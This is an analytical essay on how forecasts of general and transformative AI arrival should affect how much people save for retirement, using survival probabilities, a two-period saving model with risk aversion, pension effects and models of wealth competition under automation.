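On the forecasting platform Metaculus, about 1,900 people have predicted when someone will announce the first general AI system. By autumn 2026 their median was 8 November 2030. They gave a quarter of the probability to dates before late March 2028 and another quarter to dates after October 2036. According to a copy of the question on the site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it, among other requirements.

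Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances for those years are roughly 20%, 40% and 60%.

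The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at one job inside one company, while the expert panel's AGI has to beat strong professionals at almost everything at a tolerable price. None of these milestones is transformative AI, so ordinary life could continue for some time after any of them. But much of the gap is real disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. So a saver who trusted one expert would still face a wide range of dates.

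### How long an ordinary world might last

If transformative AI has a constant 7% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived is 93% after one year and about 70% (0.93^5) after five. The median wait is between nine and ten years, which is a short timeline.

The same calculation works for Amodei's and Alexander's figures if the yearly chance stays constant between the dates they named. The Amodei column uses the three-year end of his hunch and his 95% for ten years. Alexander's column starts at the end of 2026 and assumes that the pace he expects from 2034 to 2045 continues after 2045.

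| Chance that the AI has not arrived | 7% a year | Alexander | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 70% | 59% | 26% |
| After 10 years | 48% | 44% | 5% |
| After 30 years | 11% | 13% | below 5% |

All three columns support careful plans for the next few years. Even on Amodei's figures, the most aggressive here, there is about a 79% chance that his country of geniuses won't exist in a year and a 63% chance that it won't in two. An employee who loses their job in that time will need cash for rent. Someone who takes out a five-year loan that they could repay only if AI made everyone rich has at least a 26% chance of being unable to repay it. An emergency fund, rent money and a limit on debt therefore fit every forecast here. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about plans for coping with AI itself. In his view, a plan that works only if superintelligence arrives after 2027 is a bad one,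 but so is a plan that fails, with no fallback, if the crucial events come later.

Uncertainty about timing gives much less support to a pension thirty years away. Suppose, as in the break-even example, that savings become useless once AI arrives. If AI has a 7% chance of arriving each year, a 37-year-old who plans to retire at 67 has an 11% chance of reaching retirement in an ordinary world. The pension also has to be useful throughout retirement, and the average chance that AI still hasn't arrived between ages 67 and 87 is only about 6%. The basic pension in the example was worth its cost only if the chance of an ordinary old age was above 10%, so uncertainty about timing would not justify it. On Amodei's figures, the chance is already below 5% by the start of retirement.

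For a 62-year-old who retires in five years, the chance that AI won't have arrived by retirement is 70% if its chance of arriving is 7% a year, and 26% on Amodei's figures. Both are above 10%. The possibility that AI will take longer than expected is therefore a good reason to prepare for a retirement in 2031, but a poor reason to prepare for one in 2056. The expert panel's figures do leave about an even chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2056, but people who accept them don't have short timelines.

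### Doubt about what happens after arrival

A young person who expects superhuman AI soon but saves for old age must therefore doubt something besides the timing. They may think savings could still be needed after AI arrives. The chance of needing the savings is then the chance that AI doesn't arrive, plus the chance that it does multiplied by the chance that savings still matter afterwards.

If that last chance is 20%, the person who expects AI at 7% a year should add 20% of 89% to the 11%, which gives about 29%. For someone who accepts Amodei's figures and leaves 5% for no arrival, the result is 24%. The two forecasts differ greatly about the next ten years but give nearly the same reason to have a pension in thirty. The saver's beliefs about life after AI arrives matter far more than the date. This argument doesn't work for someone who is virtually certain that AI will bring extinction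 or free abundance, because they would put that last chance close to zero instead of 20%.

Many people who take short timelines seriously share this doubt. Alexander thinks there is only a 50% chance that, ten years after AI becomes able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will be doing half of them. He blames regulation for most of the possible delay. He expects superhuman AI sooner than that, so many people could still be working in offices several years after AI surpasses the best human minds. Amodei also expects a delay between the arrival of such AI and its economic effects, and thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could take anywhere from one year to, at a stretch, five years to follow.

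Metaculus users have forecast conditions five years after AGI. Their median forecast is that about 40% of Americans will be employed, with the middle half of the probability between 18% and 56%. They expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year, with a range from 3.4% to 11.6%. That would be extraordinarily fast growth, but many people would still work for pay, and some of those without jobs would presumably need savings. Only 28 people answered the employment question and 35 the growth question, so these forecasts are weak evidence.

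Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, while Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%. Metaculus can't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, which is a reason to distrust its figure. Still, the disagreement shows why two people with the same AI timelines might make opposite decisions about a pension.

### Doubt about the forecast itself

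A believer may also save because the whole forecast could be wrong. Forecasters who build mathematical models often explicitly allow for this. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its model of when an "automated coder" would arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. For one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, the model gave a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems. His adjustment roughly doubled the chance of no arrival by 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%, which matters to a household saving for a late arrival.

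Halstead's colleague Eli Lifland had made a similar allowance the year before. The group's earlier model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland moved his own median to 2030 because the model might contain mistakes. He now thinks 2030 was the better estimate.

Doubt about a forecasting model can matter a lot over thirty years. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a model that gives Amodei's figures, but thinks there's a 20% chance that the whole approach is mistaken and the true chance of arrival is only 1% a year. If the model's later pace continues, it leaves almost no chance of an ordinary world after thirty years. At 1% a year, that chance is about 74%, so the 20% doubt raises the overall chance to about 15%. Nearly all of this person's reason to have a pension therefore comes from the possibility that the model is badly wrong.

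But a forecaster can't count this doubt twice. With the same mixture of beliefs, the chance of arrival within ten years is 78%, so the forecaster should give the public that number. Amodei described 90% as about as certain as anyone can be, which suggests that he had already allowed for error. If he then justified a pension by saying he might be wrong about the 90%, his listeners could fairly ask what his real number was. Alexander's published spread does include this kind of doubt, since he explains the chance of arrival after 2045 partly as the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

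Some published forecasts also leave out possibilities that a household should include. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Alexander's dates assume no nuclear war and no international pause. Yet elsewhere he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible to stop, and he thinks a good one could gain 20 to 50 years. Part of that 40% covers pauses that start after AGI arrives. But if there is even a 10% chance of a pause that starts before AGI and lasts past 2056, the chance of no AGI in thirty years rises from 13% to about 21%.

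Past forecasts have changed a lot, which is a good reason to doubt current ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median for AGI of around 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had moved later, to December 2030. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and in November he joined his colleagues in expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by that November. Both men published these changes, which followed new evidence. Even so, a date that can move by several years within a single year is a weak basis for a decision about 2056.

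Large groups' forecasts have moved as much. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the platform's users moved their expected date for a weaker form of general AI, roughly at the level of a typical college graduate, from October 2042 to January 2026 in a year. January 2026 passed without it, and the median is now September 2027. Anthony (2020) asked the platform about the stronger system. In late October 2025, the median for that question was June 2033, about two and a half years later than it is now.

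Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the public, superforecasters and AI experts had all expected too little. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and it would have been fairly accurate to expect what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the most aggressive forecasts now expect too much. He reports that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than those forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Both can be right, since most forecasters expected much slower progress than the AI Futures Project did. Uncertainty should lead someone who expects superhuman AI soon to allow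 for both earlier and later dates, though only the later dates give them a reason to save.

### When is "I am uncertain" an empty reply?

Critics complain that forecasters use "imminent" to mean two years when they want attention and ten when someone asks about their finances. Patel raised a version of this complaint with Amodei, saying that Anthropic's cautious spending on computers would be rational for someone with more moderate timelines. Amodei answered by pointing to the delay between AI arriving and earning revenue. The same forecast can include both "an even chance within three years" and "95% within ten", but a forecaster misleads people by giving only the first figure to a government and only the second to a pension adviser.

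A forecaster can also keep moving the date back in good faith. If superhuman AI has a 7% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date will be nine to ten years away in 2026, and still nine to ten years away in 2036 if it hasn't arrived by then. But a forecaster who holds this view should say so in advance, and should never have suggested that superhuman AI was almost certain by 2030.

Vague definitions make it easy to escape a failed forecast. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could mark the prediction right or wrong a year later. Even a fairly precise forecast can be hard to grade. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't specify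 whose code would count. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some other places, while AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as a miss. The same site records a clearer failure by Musk, who had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In January 2026, just after that deadline passed, he told people not to bother saving for retirement.

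Readers of Astral Codex Ten tested Alexander's uncertainty by challenging him to bet. One argued that if AGI arrived by 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and that anyone who really gave AGI a 25% chance by then should be willing to risk $1,000 to win $3,000 on a bet about it. Others replied that AI being able to do a job doesn't mean it is doing that job. Alexander had given a 25% chance that the delay between the two would be under three years, so one reader multiplied the two 25% figures and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI would do half of knowledge work by 2030. People can bet on that number, though it assumes that early arrival doesn't make rapid adoption more likely.

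Alexander's defenders had a good answer because he had published the delay, with probabilities, before anyone asked for a bet. Some also suggested that jobs might change without disappearing. Another reader objected that this would be a different prediction and "much harder to falsify", since people could have said the same about WhatsApp. The objection is right, because if an AI that could do 90% of office jobs would be compatible with any level of employment afterwards, employment figures can't be evidence for or against the forecast.

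Uncertainty about timing is a substantive reply when the forecaster uses the same probabilities for every decision and will change them if the predicted events don't happen. If the person who is 80% confident in Amodei's figures otherwise expects a 1% chance each year, their confidence in those figures should fall only slightly, to about 67%, after three years without the AI, but to about 18% after ten. A forecaster who is still 80% confident after ten years because timing was always uncertain is no longer making a forecast that evidence could change.

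## How much should someone save if savings may turn out useless?

A saver who has settled on one set of probabilities still has to decide how much to save. Putting the first few per cent of pay into a pension does much more good than putting in the last few, because it pays for food and heating in old age rather than better holidays. Someone who doubts that they will need the money could save less, but still enough to cover the essentials. How much less depends on what money would be worth in each future they think possible, and on how much they would mind being poor.

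### What money is worth in four futures

The marginal value of money is how much good one more unit of it would do its owner. A saver might see a 40% chance of human extinction before they retire, a 27% chance of abundance that everyone shares, a 13% chance of a disruption in which AI takes their wages and nothing replaces that income, and a 20% chance of an ordinary world.

Money is worth nothing if humanity is extinct, and most people who expect abundance assume that abundance will make it almost worthless too. The opening post of *Rational retirement plans* argues that happiness stops rising above a certain income, so once a dollar a month buys everything a person needs, more dollars are useless. A commenter replied that happiness seems to rise with the logarithm of income, without a ceiling, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. On a logarithmic scale, someone who consumes a hundred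 times as much gets a hundredth of the benefit from each extra purchase. But if they consume more because everything became a hundred times cheaper, each saved dollar also buys a hundred times as much, and the two effects cancel. Savings become worthless only if the benefit of extra purchases falls faster than prices do. The calculations below assume that it does, which is plausible but not certain.

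Disruption is the future in which a person can become poorer while the world becomes richer. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models this with a household that receives a share of the economy's total consumption. In the model, powerful AI either ends consumption permanently or raises the total while cutting the household's share. If total consumption doubles while the household's share falls from 60% to 20%, the household consumes a third less than before. Money saved beforehand would be worth at least as much to this household as to an ordinary pensioner. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) adds that wealth might determine who benefits from AI labour.

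If money is worth as much in the disruption as in an ordinary world, the chance that this saver's money will matter is 13% plus 20%, or about a third. The calculation should use this probability, called p below, rather than the 20% chance of an ordinary world.

### Yaari's result: a chance of death acts like impatience

Anyone who saves for old age may die before spending the money, so economists have long studied how much to save when savings may turn out useless. Irving Fisher wrote in 1930 that a man who expects to die soon asks himself, "instead of piling up for the remote future, why shouldn't I enjoy myself". Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, worked out how people who don't know when they will die should spread their spending over the years. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic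 Force of Mortality*, explain that the yearly death rate is added to the rate at which a person already discounts future enjoyment. Someone who cares 2% less about next year than about this year, and has a 1% chance of dying in between, should plan roughly as if they were certain to survive but cared 3% less about next year.

If AI has a 7% chance each year of making savings useless, that adds about seven percentage points to the saver's annual discount rate, whether the cause is extinction or abundance. The LessWrong commenter lexande noted that a similar calculation works the same way "for happy or unhappy reasons".

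The result can change if people can buy annuities, which are contracts that pay an income for life. Insurers can pay survivors more than a bank would because they keep the money of customers who die early. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, which builds on Yaari's work, assumes that people can buy annuities at fair prices. The higher return then cancels the extra impatience, so people have no reason to plan for a poorer old age just because they may not reach it.

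No insurer sells an equivalent contract for AI. For the saver with p of one third, a fair one would pay $3 for every $1 put in, but only if money still mattered. Ordinary annuities work because customers die at different times, whereas AI would kill or enrich all of them at once. A seller who thought an ordinary world likely would also expect to lose heavily on the contract. People who expect transformative AI therefore have to save at the same returns as everyone else, with nothing to offset their extra impatience.

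### The two-period model

We can use a simple model to work out how much extra impatience should reduce saving. A person's life has two periods of equal length, work and retirement. The person earns 1 while working, saves a share s and spends the rest, 1 − s. Savings earn nothing above inflation, so the person has s to spend in retirement. Money matters in retirement with probability p.

The model also needs a measure of how badly a shortfall hurts. Economists usually assume that one more unit of money is worth 1/c^γ to a person spending c, where γ (gamma) is the person's relative risk aversion. If γ is 1, halving a person's spending doubles the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 3, halving it makes the extra dollar worth eight times as much, so this person will give up much more to avoid poverty.

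At the best level of saving, the person can't gain by moving one more dollar from one period to the other. A dollar spent now is worth 1/(1 − s)^γ. A dollar saved is worth 1/s^γ, but only with probability p, so on average it is worth p/s^γ. Setting the two equal gives

1/(1 − s)^γ = p/s^γ.

Multiplying both sides by s^γ gives (s/(1 − s))^γ = p, and taking the γth root gives the rule:

s/(1 − s) = p^(1/γ).

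The left side is spending in retirement as a fraction of spending while working. When p is 1, the person spends the same amount in retirement as while working, and saves half of their income. That is far more than real households save, because this person is retired for half of their adult life and has no pension, but it serves as a baseline.

Now let p be one third, which means the person is two-thirds sure that their savings will turn out useless. If γ is 1, then s/(1 − s) is also one third, so s is 25%, or half of the normal amount. If γ is 3, then s/(1 − s) is the cube root of one third, about 0.69, so s is 0.69/1.69, or 41%. A person this afraid of being poor should still save 82% as much as usual.

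Assuming that working life and retirement are equally long hardly affects the comparison. If working life lasts twice as long as retirement, the normal amount to save falls to a third of income, and the two savers set aside 43% and 77% of that amount.

Research on ordinary retirement applies the same formula year by year. *Spending Retirement on Planet Vulcan* (Milevsky and Huang, 2011) considers a 65-year-old with $100 of savings, no pension and a 5% chance of living to 100. If γ is 4 and savings earn 2.5% above inflation, the retiree should spend $4.61 in the first year and plan to spend $2.18 in the year they turn 100. This plan is consistent with expecting to die before 100. Planned spending at 100 is 47% of initial spending because 0.05^(1/4) is 0.47. If γ were 1, it would be only 5%.

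Published estimates of relative risk aversion are only a rough guide to realistic values of γ, because they measure dislike of risk separately from willingness to let spending vary over time, while γ represents both in the two-period model. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' preference for publishing larger estimates, they found a mean of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

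Readers can estimate their own γ from how they would split their money between shares and bonds. Under Milevsky and Huang's assumptions about returns, an investor with a γ of 4 would hold 40% in shares and 60% in bonds, while one with a γ of 1 would borrow to hold shares worth 150% of their money. By the same formula, a γ of 3 corresponds to about half in shares, which is an ordinary portfolio.

### Pensions, existing wealth and the size of a mistake

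Most people have some income in old age that they didn't save themselves. Suppose that the state pays a pension worth 0.3 of working income in every future where money matters. Retirement spending is then s + 0.3, and the rule becomes

(s + 0.3)/(1 − s) = p^(1/γ).

Because the state now pays for the heating, the normal amount of saving falls from 50% of income to 35%. Private saving now mostly buys comforts, and a person who probably won't need them can give up many of them. With p at one third and γ at 1, the best amount to save is only 2.5% of income, about 7% of normal. With γ at 3, it is 23% of income, or 66% of normal.

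The table gives the best amount to save as a percentage of what the same person would save if an ordinary old age were certain.

| Chance that savings matter | No pension, γ = 1 | No pension, γ = 3 | Pension of 0.3, γ = 1 | Pension of 0.3, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 54% | 0% | 14% |
| 11% | 20% | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| One third | 50% | 82% | 7% | 66% |
| 70% | 82% | 94% | 67% | 89% |

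If two people agree that savings have an 11% chance of mattering, one could therefore save nothing and the other 65% of the normal amount without either making a mistake.

Pensions have a similar effect on people who have already retired. In Milevsky and Huang's example, a retiree with a γ of 4 and a pension of $5 a year can take $5.55 from each $100 of savings in the first year, compared with $4.61 without the pension. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2018), in *Retirement Spending and Biological Age*, show that people with a pension and a low γ may sensibly spend all their savings and live on the pension if they survive that long. They accept that their standard of living would then drop, because they probably won't live to see it.

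The saver has to be able to count on the pension in the futures where they would need it. A government that has lost most of its income tax revenue because AI has taken the jobs might not pay it. If the person who puts a 20% chance on an ordinary world and 13% on disruption would get the pension only in the ordinary world, their best saving rises from 7% of normal to 48% when γ is 1, and from 66% to just over 100% when γ is 3. So a cautious person could be two-thirds sure that savings will be useless and still be right to save as much as someone who ignores AI. Most of this saving is due to the 13% chance of having neither wages nor a pension.

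Existing wealth works like a more reliable pension. A person who already has 0.3 put aside for retirement needs to add only 7% or 66% as much as they otherwise would. Soares kept the retirement account from his time at Google, so his decision not to contribute again is easier to justify than never having saved. The LessWrong post *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* describes an "elbow" in the value of money to its writer, at the point where they could live on their investments. Each extra dollar brings them closer to not having to work until they reach that point, after which a dollar matters much less.

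The same writer says that little they could buy in 2026 would improve their life, so they give up little by saving, even if the savings will probably turn out useless. Many other people could improve their lives a lot by buying more now, but still lack the emergency fund that makes sense under any current forecast.

Choosing the wrong amount also costs some people much more than others. One measure of a mistake is the percentage of total spending, now and in retirement, that a person would give up to have the best plan instead. Suppose p is one third and the reliable pension is 0.3. A person with a γ of 1 loses the equivalent of 12% of their spending by saving the normal amount, but only about 0.1% by saving nothing. A more cautious person, with a γ of 3, loses about 5% by saving the normal amount and 22% by saving nothing. The more cautious person therefore has little reason to change an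 ordinary pension and a good reason not to cancel it.

lexande worked through a similar case, with a γ of 1 and no state pension. Alice has $5 million in savings and expected income, which she plans to spend at $100,000 a year over 50 years. She then learns that there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. Her best response, if she can move money freely between years, is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. lexande called the resulting gain tiny and thought that only people who are very confident about AI, in either direction, should make a major change to their spending.

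The sums are right, but they support a slightly different conclusion. Alice's spending over the next five years should rise by 82%, which most people would call a major change, but the benefit is small, worth about the same to her as spending 3% more every year. If she had to pay much interest or give up investment returns to spend the money sooner, the benefit could disappear. Alice could therefore believe the forecast completely, ignore it in her budget, and be only slightly worse off.

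### Denkenberger's rule

Denkenberger started building a complicated model in 2025 but proposed a rule of thumb instead, because people are more likely to use one. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* advises readers to estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they plan to retire, and to save that percentage of what they would save in a normal world. Someone who puts the chance at one third would save a third of the normal amount.

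The rule gives too low a figure for a person without a pension, for whom the two-period model gives 50% if γ is 1 and 82% if γ is 3. With a pension of 0.3, the model gives 7% if γ is 1 and 66% if γ is 3, so the rule is much too high in the first case and much too low in the second. It is right if γ is about 1.5, which is a plausible value, so the rule is a reasonable guess if one number has to serve everyone with a decent state pension. It is a poor guide for people who would find poverty either unusually frightening or fairly easy to bear.

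The rule tends to be too low for cautious people because it averages over several futures, and a person lives through only one. Someone who saves a third of the normal amount and then reaches an ordinary old age will have a third of the usual savings but the same need for money. Denkenberger's early calculations suggested that people who want the usual confidence of not running out of money should save somewhat more than the rule implies.

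X also leaves out futures in which transformative AI has arrived and savings still matter, though Denkenberger mentions some of these, such as a world with no universal income or with one too small to live on well. For the 37-year-old who thinks AI has a 7% chance of arriving each year, X is 11%, while p, which allows for such futures, was 29%. With the pension, the best amount of saving at that p is 62% of normal if γ is 3, which is more than five times what the rule recommends. It is still nothing if γ is 1.

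Denkenberger's defence is that most of his readers are young and can save more later if AI turns out to be slow. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury's 2012 paper addresses a similar question by comparing retirees who can adjust their spending as they learn about their health with retirees who know their future death rates from the start. If risk aversion (γ) is above 1, the retirees who expect to learn more can spend more at first because they can cut back later, though the difference was relatively minor in numerical examples. A 30-year-old has more room to adjust than a retiree because they have decades of wages ahead. But in the disruption they would lose those wages and couldn't make up the missing contributions.

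He also makes exceptions to the rule. People who expect AI to take their jobs soon should save more, although he suspects that learning to change jobs quickly would help them more than money would. A generous employer match is another exception, and it matters most to someone who would otherwise save very little. If an employer doubles every contribution, the person with the 0.3 pension, a γ of 1 and a p of one third should raise their own saving from 2.5% of income to nearly 14%. For the person with a γ of 3, the match slightly lowers the best contribution, because they can fund the same retirement with less of their own money.

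The post drew only a few replies. Vasco Grilo pointed to a detailed financial life model by Joel Becker that takes advanced AI into account, and Denkenberger agreed that it was "way better than my heuristic". Dylan Richardson objected that if a person is only a chain of connected mental states, saving for retirement becomes more like saving for somebody else the further away retirement is. Richardson would save for a retirement five or ten years away but not a later one, and Nick Laing agreed.

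Richardson's argument doesn't depend on AI, but it matters to critics who infer people's forecasts from their pension savings, because someone who cares half as much about their future self as about their present self will save as though p were half as large.

In a reply in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a computer science student said that share prices do not yet reflect short AI timelines. The student planned to buy AI shares as protection against losing work to automation, and hoped for thousandfold returns. Denkenberger thought the plan sounded reasonable but suggested some diversification. That advice is sound, because AI shares could collapse if AI falls short of expectations, which is also when the student would need an ordinary pension.

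Denkenberger and the student also disagreed about what to do with money that doesn't go into a pension. Some people suggest spending it on experiences you might otherwise miss. Denkenberger pointed out that if AI goes well, those experiences will become cheaper and easier to have, so he would rather readers gave the money to causes they care about while it can still make a difference. The student wasn't worried about missing out either, but because the dead have no regrets. Both views make spending on yourself now less valuable, so anyone who holds one and doesn't donate should save more than the model suggests.

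### Can a tiny probability justify any precaution?

If a one-third chance of needing savings can justify saving four-fifths of the usual amount, a critic may suspect, with some reason, that hedging can justify anything. In the model without a pension, a person with a γ of 3 who sees a one-in-a-million chance of needing savings should still save 2% of the normal amount. Philosophers discuss an extreme version of this problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. However little you trust the stranger, a large enough promised reward makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

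The one-in-a-million result comes from an unrealistic feature of the formula. When γ is 1 or more, having nothing to spend in old age counts as infinitely bad, so any chance of it justifies some saving. Real people nearly always have something, if only help from relatives or a charity. In the model, they should then save nothing if the probability of needing savings is below b^γ, where b is the income they would have without savings, as a fraction of working income. With a pension of 0.3, that cutoff is 30% for a γ of 1 and 2.7% for a γ of 3. Even if the only help available were worth 0.05, the cutoff for a γ of 3 would be 1 in 8,000.

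lexande suggests a limit of a different kind. People have little experience with very small probabilities and tend to overestimate any that someone draws to their attention. For personal decisions, lexande would start to discount events so unlikely that one would expect to see anything as extreme less than once in a lifetime. It is hard to say exactly where an ordinary old age would fall on that scale, but a person who gives it 11% or 20% isn't relying on a remote possibility.

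A commenter in *Rational retirement plans* defended saving with an argument that, if sound, would justify it at any probability of extinction. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the commenter argued, you can only ever experience worlds in which you survive. So even if AI kills everyone in 99% of worlds, you will find yourself in the other 1%, and in many of those you will want something to live on. But planning only for the 1% treats the good years before extinction in the other 99% as worthless. The saver could instead spend the money on a holiday this summer and enjoy it in all of the worlds, including those that end in 2035.

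A small probability can justify a large sacrifice when the possible loss is large enough and the sacrifice would prevent it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a hypothetical planner, acting for all of society, who would give up a substantial share of everyone's consumption to remove a risk of extinction that seems almost negligible. The planner is protecting all of humanity's future consumption, whereas a pension protects one household from a hardship that a modest income would relieve. A household's donation also changes that risk far less than the planner's policy would. Even so, anyone who answers Musk with "what if he's wrong" should be willing to ask the same of people who consider extinction unlikely.

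Hedging also doesn't justify saving almost as usual when the probability is low and the safety net is good. Someone who gives savings a 5% chance of mattering and can rely on the 0.3 pension, but still saves 90% of the normal amount, would need a γ of about 28 for that to be the best plan. At a γ of 7, the top of the range that Elminejad and colleagues report for finance, they should save about 61%. They may have other reasons to save this much, such as an employer's match or peace of mind. But if the 5% chance is the only reason they give, a critic can reasonably think that they either haven't done the calculation or don't believe the 5%.

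## Could powerful AI make savings matter more?

Some people save more because they expect powerful AI, rather than as a hedge against the forecast being wrong. If machines do most of the work, wages could collapse while profits go to whoever owns the machines. People who bought shares beforehand would receive part of those profits.

The worry that machines will hurt workers is two centuries old. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but he had changed his mind by 1821 (Krugman 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*).

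### Wages and shares

Suppose workers receive 60% of an economy's income as wages, and the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and anything else productive besides labour) receive the other 40%. Suppose AI then triples total income. The table shows the yearly income of three households if the share going to wages falls to 10%, and if it falls only to 30%.

| Household | Before AI | Wages fall to 10% of income | Wages fall to 30% of income |
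|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| $1.25 million in shares paying 4% | $50,000 | $337,500 | $262,500 |
| Wages and $125,000 in shares | $55,000 | $58,750 | $101,250 |

In the 10% case, the household without shares loses half its income, while the shareholders receive almost seven times as much as before. To keep its original income, a working household would need about $109,000 in shares, an amount that would otherwise have been a modest supplement to a pension.

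In the 30% case, wages have halved as a share of income, but total income has tripled, so every worker earns 50% more. A worker who earns $75,000 instead of $50,000 needs savings less, even though the gap between workers and shareholders has grown enormously. Automation therefore makes savings more necessary only if wages fall in absolute terms, or if the worker minds being much poorer than other people.

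Economists disagree about whether wages would fall. In the model used in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a firm with AI needs fewer workers to produce the same output. But if AI also makes an extra worker more productive, more AI raises real wages across the economy. Today's AI may have that effect on productivity, while a system that does everything a worker does at lower cost may not.

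### Maresca's race for wealth

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, modelled how people might behave if they expected wealth to determine who gets the earnings of automated labour. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, identical households divide their income between spending, capital and bonds, and share a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI replaces every human worker. The total amount of labour stays the same, but its wages go to the households that control the AI.

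Each household's share of this AI labour is proportional to (its capital ÷ average capital)^λ, with capital measured on the day the AI arrives. If λ is 0, every household gets an AI worker that earns what its human workers would have earned. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more.

Capital earns 36% of income in the model, so before AI arrives, a household with 10% more capital than its neighbours has an income only about 3.6% higher. After AI arrives, with λ at 1, its income is 10% higher, because the extra capital also gives it a larger share of what used to be wages. Every household therefore tries to build up more capital than the others before AI arrives.

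Maresca ran the model with two forecasts, one based on estimates by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus, which put more probability on the next few years. The table shows the first-year interest rates.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no competition) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
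| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Interest rates rise because people who lend money instead of buying capital want compensation for giving up a chance at more AI labour, which only capital provides. Meanwhile, the ordinary return on capital falls because households are accumulating so much of it.

The households in the model begin by saving around 80% of the economy's output, a figure that Maresca calls extreme. Since they all do the same, none gets ahead, and all would be better off if they could agree to save less. A real household that expects transformative AI could get ahead, because most other households are not competing to save more, but in that case interest rates would rise much less.

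The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that wealth decides who controls AI labour. Without that assumption (λ = 0), the same households with the same forecasts spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. Most of the effect comes from moving λ from 0 to 1, and raising it from 1 to 4 adds only one to three percentage points. Someone who expects powerful AI soon therefore can't use the model to decide whether to save more or less without first forming a view on how society would divide the earnings of AI.

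Two other assumptions favour saving. The model leaves out extinction, which would make the capital worthless. It also fixes the amount of AI labour, so households compete for it, when in practice companies could build more. But the model may make saving look more wasteful than it is, because it treats AI's arrival date as independent of saving. In practice savings pay for data centres, which might bring AI sooner and make everyone richer earlier.

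### The "permanent underclass"

A popular version of this argument in Silicon Valley is that people have only a few years left to become rich. After that, AI would do all the work, nobody would be able to earn their way up, and everyone without a stake in the AI companies would belong to a "permanent underclass".

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco who interviews AI researchers about their beliefs, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the phrase is in many ways an edgy joke. But she had also met many young workers who took jobs at AI companies specifically because they feared being trapped. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early to join an AI company. These people made major career decisions because of a forecast, which is better evidence of belief than a pension contribution, though it isn't conclusive because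 the jobs also pay extraordinarily well.

In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun says most economists and AI experts don't expect the extreme scenario, and she calls an underclass a policy choice. She herself worries about the next few years, when AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain.

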